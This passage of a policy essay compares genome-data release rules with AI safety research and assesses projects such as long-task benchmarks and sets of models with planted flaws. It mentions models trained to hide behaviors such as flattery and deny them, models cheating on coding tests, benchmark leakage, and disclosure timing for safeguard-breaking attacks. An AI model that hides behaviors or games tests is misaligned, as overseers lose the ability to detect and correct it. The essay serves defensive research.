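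According to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), the idea of releasing genome data at once came from the roundworm biologists with whom John Sulston and Robert Waterston worked. These biologists had shared unfinished maps for years because it helped their laboratories coordinate and catch errors.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* contains the agreed text, which covered all human sequence from large publicly funded centers. The centers were to put this sequence in the public domain and release assemblies (stretches pieced together from shorter readings) as soon as possible. Some centers would automatically release assemblies longer than 1,000 bases every day. Finished sequence was to go to the public databases immediately.

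Officially, everyone at the meeting endorsed the principles, including people from the British, American, German and Japanese programs. They voted by a show of hands and only for themselves, since most could not commit their funders. The geneticist Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, later doubted that even a majority had been in favor. He thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check that its machines were working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a rival kind of sequencing laboratory, objected in *Science* to making everyone release unreviewed results.

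Sulston's answer was to label unfinished sequence clearly and keep it separate from finished sequence, so that cautious users could ignore it. In practice, centers often missed the goal of daily release, and some were still releasing data only once a quarter in 1997.

#### What the project gained

The principles helped centers avoid sequencing the same DNA twice. Each center announced which regions it planned to work on, and from 1997 it could claim only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before. A center that withheld its data would therefore soon lose the right to reserve new regions. Open data also made it easier for centers to check one another's work and spot those that were slow or careless. Elbert Branscomb, who led the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation".

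Early release also made it harder to patent raw sequence. Companies were applying for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody knew, and a published fragment is no longer new. The drug company Merck had already paid Waterston's laboratory to put thousands of these fragments in a public database within 48 hours, because it feared that other companies' broad patents would obstruct its research. But early release could also cause a German laboratory to lose the rights to a genuine invention, because American inventors could apply for a patent up to a year after publication, while many other countries allowed no delay.

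#### How funders enforced the rule

The Wellcome Trust made the principles a condition of its sequencing grants in 1996. NIH told its grantees to release data "as rapidly as possible", but it couldn't forbid patents, because American law lets universities patent what they invent with federal money. NIH instead discouraged patents on raw sequence and said it would watch for them. Later, NIH required its largest centers to deposit raw data every 24 hours and, according to *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, counted only public data when it judged whether they had met their goals.

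Germany was harder to persuade. Its research ministry let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave a group of German companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 American officials warned the ministry that a program with such restrictions wasn't really part of the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, a leader of the German sequencing work, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted the sequencing laboratories. It later told Maxson Jones and colleagues that it couldn't trace any patents to the privileged access.

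The warning was credible because NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the human sequencing and could have finished without Germany.

### The right to publish first

Daily release meant that anyone could download a sequence and publish the most interesting analysis before the people who produced the data did. Later rules were meant to protect those people without slowing the release.

| Year | Rule | What to release, and when | Protection for the producers |
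| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | US genome project policy | Maps and sequences, within six months | The six months themselves |
| 1996 | Bermuda Principles | Human sequence, daily if possible | None at first |
| 2000 | NIH genome institute policy | Raw shotgun readings as well | They could publish first on the whole assembly, but anyone could publish on particular genes |
| 2003 | Fort Lauderdale report | Data from any project set up mainly as a resource for others, rapidly and before publication | Users should acknowledge them |
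| 2009 | Toronto statement | More kinds of genetic and protein data, before publication | They should announce their planned analyses, and ideally get no more than a year to publish the overall ones first |

By the time The Scientist published *Revisiting Bermuda*, sequencing centers had to release assemblies longer than 2,000 bases within 24 hours and raw reads within a week. The Fort Lauderdale meeting extended rapid release to "community resource projects", a description that fits almost any focused research organization. But the arrangement relied on etiquette, which had more force among academics than companies. A biologist who rushed to publish an analysis someone else had planned might annoy the people who would review her next paper, while a company that used the data privately had little to fear.

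Small safety teams have the same worry, because a company with more computers could analyze a new dataset in a weekend. A year's head start would be too long when models change every few months, but a team could announce its main analysis and ask others not to publish the same one for three months. Companies could still train on the dataset during that time, and for many safety datasets the team would want them to.

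### Genes that Celera sequenced first

The best evidence that openness helped later research comes from Venter's company, Celera, which started sequencing the human genome in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data for free if their work wasn't commercial. Drug companies paid $5–15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data needed a license. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene again, and the project had done this for all of Celera's genes by 2003.

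In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams used this difference in timing to compare 1,682 genes that had spent up to two years under Celera's terms with other genes first sequenced in 2001. By 2009 the Celera genes averaged 1.2 publications each, against 2.1 for the others. About 3% of the Celera genes featured in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

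Celera's genes might have been less interesting to researchers, because the public project had targeted some medically important genes first. Williams found signs of this in the number of papers about each gene before 2001, so she tried two other comparisons. One followed the same genes over time and found that research on a gene increased in the first year after the restrictions ended. The other compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that followed in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would be in. The second group had fewer known links to traits for years afterwards, and the results were consistent with a permanent loss of about one year of research. Across her comparisons, Williams estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%.

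That is a large effect for such a short restriction, but the study can't show whether Celera was bad for science overall. The company's entry pushed the public project to work faster, and Issues in Science and Technology argues that the genome would otherwise have been sequenced later. Some researchers may also have switched from Celera's genes to free ones, which would make the loss to biology smaller than the difference between the two groups. A later study of gene patents by Williams and Bhaven Sampat found no important effect on follow-on research, so the damage may depend on the kind of restriction.

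Williams compared free data with restricted data. Her results are a good reason for a safety funder to insist on free access and a simple license, but they provide little evidence about whether a dataset needs to come out today or next month, because she did not compare daily release with quarterly release.

### When publication spoils the result

A test for an AI model can stop working after its release if the model is trained on the answers, whereas a DNA sequence stays accurate however many people read it.

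SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, was for a while a standard measure of how well models write code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful for this. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), the audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and in at least 82 of them (59.4%) the tests rejected correct solutions.

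The audit supports keeping benchmark problems secret, because models had learned from the public ones, but outsiders can find faulty problems only if they can read them. Keeping the benchmark secret would also not have been enough to stop models from learning the answers, because the original bugs and their fixes were already online.

Suppose a safety team writes 400 dangerous requests, publishes a random half and keeps the rest private. A model would refuse 60% of either half. Its developer then trains it, perhaps by accident, on 50 of the public requests, and it learns to refuse all 50. If nothing else changes, its score on the public half rises to (50 + 0.6 × 150)/200, or 70%, while its score on the private half stays at 60%. Anyone who saw only the public score would think the model had become safer. A ten-point gap between two sets of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, so comparing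 the two scores would reveal the leak.

Someone outside the team should check private tests for mistakes, and no developer should see them early. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI, which had paid for its FrontierMath problems, had access to most of them. The Bermuda Principles were meant to prevent this kind of privileged position. A secure enclave like the one Google and its partners tried would help keep the questions private during the test.

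### What to release, hold back or share in stages

An organization should release its tools as soon as another team can run them. A free sandbox could save dozens of small organizations from building their own, and outside users will find bugs that its engineers missed. Software doesn't need to be released every night, but waiting until a paper is published would waste months.

Negative results are just as urgent to release, and researchers have less reason to publish them. If a team spends two months finding that a promising detector works no better than chance and doesn't report it, five other teams could spend a combined ten months repeating the work. A two-page note with the code attached would be enough to prevent this.

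Methods should usually be public as well, because nobody can check a claim that a training method makes models more honest without knowing how the method works. The main objection is that some safety methods also make models more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human preferences partly as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. But secrecy is a weak defense, because the companies best able to exploit a method hire from the same small field and run similar experiments. Withholding it may mainly keep it from independent researchers. A program could still withhold a method that adds a lot of capability and little safety, but someone outside the program should decide, since the research lead will want to publish.

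Test items that are still in use are the clearest case for delaying release. The team can still publish how it wrote them, a sample, and the results. It should also release each batch once it is retired, so that outsiders can check old scores and look for mistakes. A team testing a detector of planted flaws, for example, would publish the code that plants the flaws but keep secret which models in the current test contain them.

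Vulnerabilities should be published on a timetable. Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a company can leave the flaw unfixed, and its customers won't know they are at risk. Publishing on the first day would give attackers time to exploit the flaw before the company fixes it.

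A way to break a model's safeguards fits this timetable less well than an ordinary bug does. The same trick may work on models from several companies, so the team has to warn them all at the same time. The companies may manage only a partial fix, and nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. At the deadline, the team could publish what kind of attack works, on which models and how often, and give the exact prompts only to researchers who are testing defenses. Withholding the prompts makes the result harder to check, but a second team that has them can confirm it.

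### Rules for rival companies

No two funders pay for 90% of safety research. If Glass.ai's count is right, about two-fifths of the field works for four AI companies, which fund their own research and decide how much of it to publish. A charity can put conditions on its grantees, but it can't impose them on Google DeepMind.

Governments could require companies to report serious vulnerabilities and incidents, since the public has an interest in those. A law requiring companies to publish useful methods or failed experiments would be much harder to write, because only the companies know what they have tried.

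Companies might share some results out of self-interest, as Merck did. A company that sells coding agents could pay for a public test of whether such agents commit sabotage if it feared that a rival's accident would frighten everyone's customers. It has less reason to give away a method that makes its product safer than its rivals' products.

A shared service could give companies a reason to report newly discovered attacks. In the early 1990s a British center supplied gene researchers with DNA samples and a database on condition that they sent back their results, and those who didn't cooperate had to wait for service. A safety organization could run a similar exchange. Companies that reported attacks promptly would get immediate warnings about everyone else's, and the others would hear at the public deadline. The organization would have to make an exception for the most dangerous attacks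 and warn every affected company at once, to avoid leaving users unprotected.

Safety funders have no common rule on when results should be released. The US National Science Foundation, which has supported some safety research, asks applicants for a plan to manage and share their data but lets them propose the details. Convergent promised researchers free use without specifying when, and ARIA wanted its canceled machine-learning organization to hold back results rather than release them immediately.

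A funder could borrow NIH's rule and count a tool or dataset as delivered only when other people can download it. Private tests and undisclosed vulnerabilities would count once an outside reviewer had seen them and agreed on a release date. These rules could conflict with a company's right to redact what researchers learn from its models, so the team should settle this before signing an access agreement. If the company later blocks a result, the funder can still pay the team for its work but shouldn't count the result as delivered.

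## Which safety deliverables fit a time-limited engineering organization

A funder who has settled when results should come out still has to choose which deliverables to fund. She can use the six conditions to assess each proposal by asking whether someone can specify the goal, the team can measure its progress, a few leads can direct the work, the team can get the inputs it needs, the plan will still make sense after several years of AI progress, and the team can share what it makes.

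Drawing on their experience with FROs, Marblestone and Gamick look for problems that no university, company, start-up or government laboratory could solve, and they warn that a new tool needs active users. So the funder should also ask whether an existing institution will do the job anyway, and whether anyone will use the result.

She can answer each question with "yes", "partly" or "no". A single "no" should rule a project out as an FRO, because a tool that is easy to specify is still no use if nobody wants it. Each "partly" should become a go/no-go point. She should start with the goal, the likely users and the competing institutions, because a few weeks of phone calls will tell her a lot about them.

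Published proposals support only part of the case for the five candidate deliverables below. METR has said it needs longer tasks, Atlas Computing is looking for founders to work on data centers, and Evan Miyazono is designing tools for formal specifications. The acceptance tests, cost estimates and verdicts have no published source.

### Long tasks with measured human times

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon should complete about half the tasks that take an expert 12 hours, and fewer of the longer ones. To calculate a model's horizon, METR has to know how long each task takes people.

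According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite METR adopted in January had 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and had to estimate the rest.

There were also too few hard tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval was this wide because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. Adding long tasks helps. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

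METR published a further update in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but the times people would need for the new tasks are estimates. A program could therefore still add a large set of long tasks that several people had actually completed.

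#### What better timing would change

When three experts try a task, two might finish in 25 and 45 hours while the third gives up after 60. METR averages only the successful attempts, so it would record 35 hours and ignore the third expert, who found the task hardest.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for such problems. Counting failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is nearly five months of AI progress if horizons double every four months.

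But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so someone who only wants to know how fast AI is improving would gain little from more accurate human times. They matter more to a company that has promised extra safeguards once its models reach a 40-hour horizon, because it needs to know whether its models have reached it.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which might affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility. A new program could avoid the problem by assigning every expert a random mixture of short and long tasks.

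#### What 100 tasks would cost

Suppose the program wants 100 tasks that take 40 hours on average, each done by three experts, and pays the experts $150 an hour. METR assumed that rate for skilled work in another study, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert attempts | 100 tasks × 3 experts × 40 hours × $150 | $1.80 million |
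| Failed and overlong attempts | A quarter more expert time | $0.45 million |
| Task design | 130 drafts × 100 hours × $150 | $1.95 million |
| Checking | 130 drafts × 40 hours × $150 | $0.78 million |
| Staff, computing and overheads | 8 people × 2 years × $330,000 | $5.28 million |
| Total | | $10.26 million |

Only the hourly rate comes from METR, and the other quantities are rough guesses. The extra 30 drafts allow for tasks that turn out not to work. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and revised another 53 when preparing its January suite, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

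The experts' time for the planned attempts is less than a fifth of the total. Twenty people working full time could finish those attempts in 15 weeks, though finding twenty people with the right skills and enough time might take much longer.

At about $10 million, the program would cost half as much as the smallest typical FRO.

#### How soon models would outgrow it

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can already handle tasks of 30–40 hours. If Todd is right, these models would complete nearly half of the new suite on the day the program started.

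Naam's other figures imply that models complete 80% of benchmark tasks that take about nine hours. With horizons doubling every four months, they would complete 80% of 40-hour tasks about nine months later. A two-year program that released everything at the end would be more than a year too late.

Longer tasks help only for a while. Each doubling of models' horizons doubles the expert time needed to test them, so at this rate the cost of measuring human times grows eightfold every year. An FRO that spent an entire $50 million budget on expert time could pay for 100 tasks of about 1,100 hours each. Models with a 35-hour horizon would reach that length in 20 months.

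This may be too pessimistic about tasks that resemble real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours. A suite of equally messy 40-hour tasks would last at least 15 months before models could do half of it, even if horizons on such work doubled every four months, which Naam thinks is too fast.

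Messy tasks are expensive to grade, though, because software can't grade them. If three experts each spend four hours on an answer, grading it costs $1,800. Grading five attempts at each of 100 tasks would then cost $900,000 for every new model. The program could afford this for a small part of the suite.

People would probably still have to design the tasks. In one of METR's November tests, models tried to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such work within a year, so a program starting in 2028 might need far fewer designers.

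The most practical plan would release a dozen tasks each quarter and vary their length. Forty tasks of 10 hours, thirty of 20, twenty of 80 and ten of 140 need the same expert time as a hundred of 40. Some tasks could also have no maximum score, so that a better model can always score higher. METR has tried this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, comparing how much people and AI agents had to spend for the same improvement. People spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, while Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a gain of about 1.5% with up to $10,000 per run. METR had to estimate the human cost from two interviews and another model's guesses.

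As an acceptance test, the funder could require that at least two of three experts complete each task and that independent graders agree on 95% of results. The funder could also pay a separate team to spend a week trying to get passing scores by cheating, and should keep half the tasks private.

The suite's short life is the main reason to hesitate. METR might also do the work first, since its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says it must build much longer tasks. The funder should ask METR whether it wants help before hiring anyone. If it does, METR could be the program's first user instead of its competitor.

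### Public sets of models with planted flaws

Researchers who build a detector for flaws in AI models need flawed models to test it on, and some already exist. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a program called TrojAI in 2019 to detect hidden triggers in AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published some labeled models for developers to learn from and kept others for testing. In early 2026, AuditBench supplied 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, and not to disclose it when asked. In its tests, behaviors trained in using invented documents were easier to detect than those trained in using example conversations.

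Because the method of planting a flaw matters so much, a program should use many methods. Planting twenty flaws in ten ways in three families of open-weight models would produce 600 flawed models. Each also needs a control model without the flaw that has had the same amount of harmless fine-tuning. Without these controls, a detector could score perfectly by detecting fine-tuning instead of flaws.

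Because the deliverable is now the models rather than the detector, the acceptance test has to cover the models. A flawed model should show its flaw in at least 95% of the situations meant to trigger it and in fewer than 1% of others. The model should also match its twin on general ability. Then an engineer tries a few crude detectors, such as one that compares only the size of the weights. If any of them beats chance, the team has left an accidental clue and must rebuild those models.

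Even a set that passes may contain planted flaws unlike those that arise naturally. The team could test this in its first year using open-weight models that cheat on coding tests or flatter users although nobody trained them to. It could rank ten detection methods by how well they find the planted flaws, then rank them again on the natural ones. If the two rankings have little in common, the funder should stop the program before it makes hundreds more models.

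Universities and companies can produce a set like AuditBench as a research project, but they have less reason to rebuild it whenever a new family of models appears, so the rebuilding suits an FRO.

### Software for studying open-weight models

Free software for this already exists. Neel Nanda started TransformerLens in 2022 to let researchers record and change the signals inside language models. The National Deep Inference Fabric lets them do similar work on shared computers, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides trained tools that sort the signals inside its Gemma models into more recognizable patterns.

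The amount of data makes this difficult. Consider a model with 80 layers that produces 8,192 numbers in each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). At two bytes per number, recording one signal per layer takes 1.3 megabytes per token, so a billion tokens would fill 1.3 million gigabytes. Engineers have to process most of this data as the model produces it and then discard it, across dozens of chips, without slowing the model too much. They also have to adapt the software when a developer changes how its models work.

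A team could promise that its recording software will support each year's five largest open-weight models within a month of their release. The software's recordings would have to match those from a slow but simple reference program, and it could slow the model by no more than 25%. Researchers who had never spoken to the team would also have to be able to repeat ten published experiments using only the manual.

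Ten people could probably do this in three years, for about $10 million at the usual rate. With AI agents, a smaller team should be enough, since most of the work has clear right answers.

It's less obvious that the job needs a new organization. The cheapest plan might be to send engineers to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which received $9 million from the US National Science Foundation in 2024. That would also help keep the software maintained after the program ends. Recording software becomes obsolete within a year or two if nobody adapts it to new models, so an FRO that closed without finding someone to maintain it would have wasted much of its work.

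### Tools for proving software correct

In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but the proof and the methods behind it took about 20 person-years. Proof languages such as Lean, and AI systems that can write proofs in them, should now greatly reduce the labor this work requires. ARIA funds such tools.

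The specification matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a computer can prove that it does. The engineer also has to specify that the output must contain the same items as the input. Miyazono's proposed FRO would help with this step.

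The funder could test the tools on 20 widely used programs, such as ones that open image files. Ordinary engineers who didn't build the tools would have two weeks to specify each program and prove it correct. A separate team would then plant 500 bugs in the finished code. If the specifications are good, the proof checker should reject at least 475 of them. It would miss a bug only where the engineers forgot to rule something out, so the test measures how complete the specifications are, which proofs alone can't check.

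This candidate should stay useful longer than the others, because stronger models will find more proofs. It may still have trouble finding users. The developers of seL4 made it free in 2014, yet nearly every computer still runs an operating system that nobody has proved correct. Before it starts, a program should sign up two or three organizations that maintain important software, and it should count their adoption of the tools as part of the deliverable.

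### Security and verification for AI data centers

For its projects on data center security, Atlas Computing is looking for founders with experience of facilities at Security Level 5. This level, the highest on a scale RAND researchers published in 2024, is meant to stop attacks by even the most capable states.

Some of the technology is ready. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), a summary of a conference in Washington, describes OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security component that can control and verify the software a machine runs, which Chromebooks and data centers already use. At the conference, Congressman Bill Foster discussed the Chip Security Act, which relies on verifying where chips are and which a House committee had passed almost unanimously.

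One way to verify a chip's location is to send it a coded question that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal had to go there and back. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away but can't make it look closer.

Proving what a chip is computing is much harder. An operator might claim that its data center only answers customers' questions while secretly training a new model. Inspectors could require a log of all the work and repeat a random sample of it on their own machines. If 1% of the entries were false, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. But the operator could leave the secret training out of the log, so inspectors also need to know how many chips there are and how heavily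 each one is used.

A program could combine these parts into an open design that any operator could build. For the acceptance test, a separate team would run 100 workloads in a small data center and disguise training runs in 50 of them. The inspectors would have to find at least 45 of the 50 and make no more than two false accusations. Security is harder to test, because a team of hired attackers may fail where a government with ten times the budget would succeed.

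The biggest obstacle is that chip makers and data center operators have to cooperate. An FRO can design a component but can't make Nvidia install it. At the conference, Dominic Rizzo of zeroRISC, a company that works on OpenTitan, suggested protecting chip makers from some liability if they follow approved security standards. He also called the technology commercially viable. If so, companies can develop much of the security themselves, and the FRO should concentrate on verification, which is valuable mainly to governments and rivals that don't trust each other. The funder could require a chip maker to agree to a trial by month 12.

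### A method for aligning systems more capable than their overseers

This would be worth far more than all five candidates together, and nobody doubts that people would use it, but it doesn't fit a time-limited organization because nobody can write an acceptance test for it.

Suppose a team claims that systems trained with its method will take a seriously harmful action in fewer than one in a million tasks. The funder would need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident of this. She might be able to afford them, but someone would have to recognize any harmful actions, and the method is meant for systems whose work people can't reliably judge.

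Tasks with known answers, like those in the experiment where a weak model supervised a stronger one, would test only a narrower goal.

Progress would also be hard to measure halfway through. Nearly every result would need the research lead's judgment, so a large team of engineers would make slow progress even if the funder replaced the acceptance test with a panel of experts.

### A specification of human values

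This looks easier to test at first. A team could write a document that predicts how people judge 1,000 difficult cases, and the funder could compare its predictions with a survey of 10,000 people. The data would not be hard to get. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save, from people in 233 countries and territories. Answers varied by region, for example in how strongly people preferred to save the young over the old.

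But the survey would only show what people think, and a specification also has to settle what an AI system should do when they disagree. For example, suppose Ann ranks three policies A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cat ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each policy therefore loses to another by majority vote, even though the team knows exactly what everyone wants. The team has to choose a rule for combining the rankings, and people who lose under that rule have a reason to reject it.

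AI companies publish written principles for their models, and they can finish these documents because they have the authority to decide what their own products should do. A nonprofit has no such authority over companies or governments, so it can't expect them to adopt its answer. The project fails the condition on goals and would probably struggle to find users.

A dataset of moral judgments from fifty countries could still be a good project for a focused research organization, as long as the founders didn't call the dataset a specification of human values.

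### The candidates against the conditions

None of the ratings in the table comes from a published proposal.

| Candidate | Clear goal | Measurable progress | A few leads can direct it | Inputs available | Plan outlasts change | Outputs can be shared | No one else will do it | Someone will use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long tasks with human times | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
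| Models with planted flaws | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Software for studying open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Tools for proving software correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Data center security and verification | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Aligning systems more capable than their overseers | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
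| A specification of human values | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
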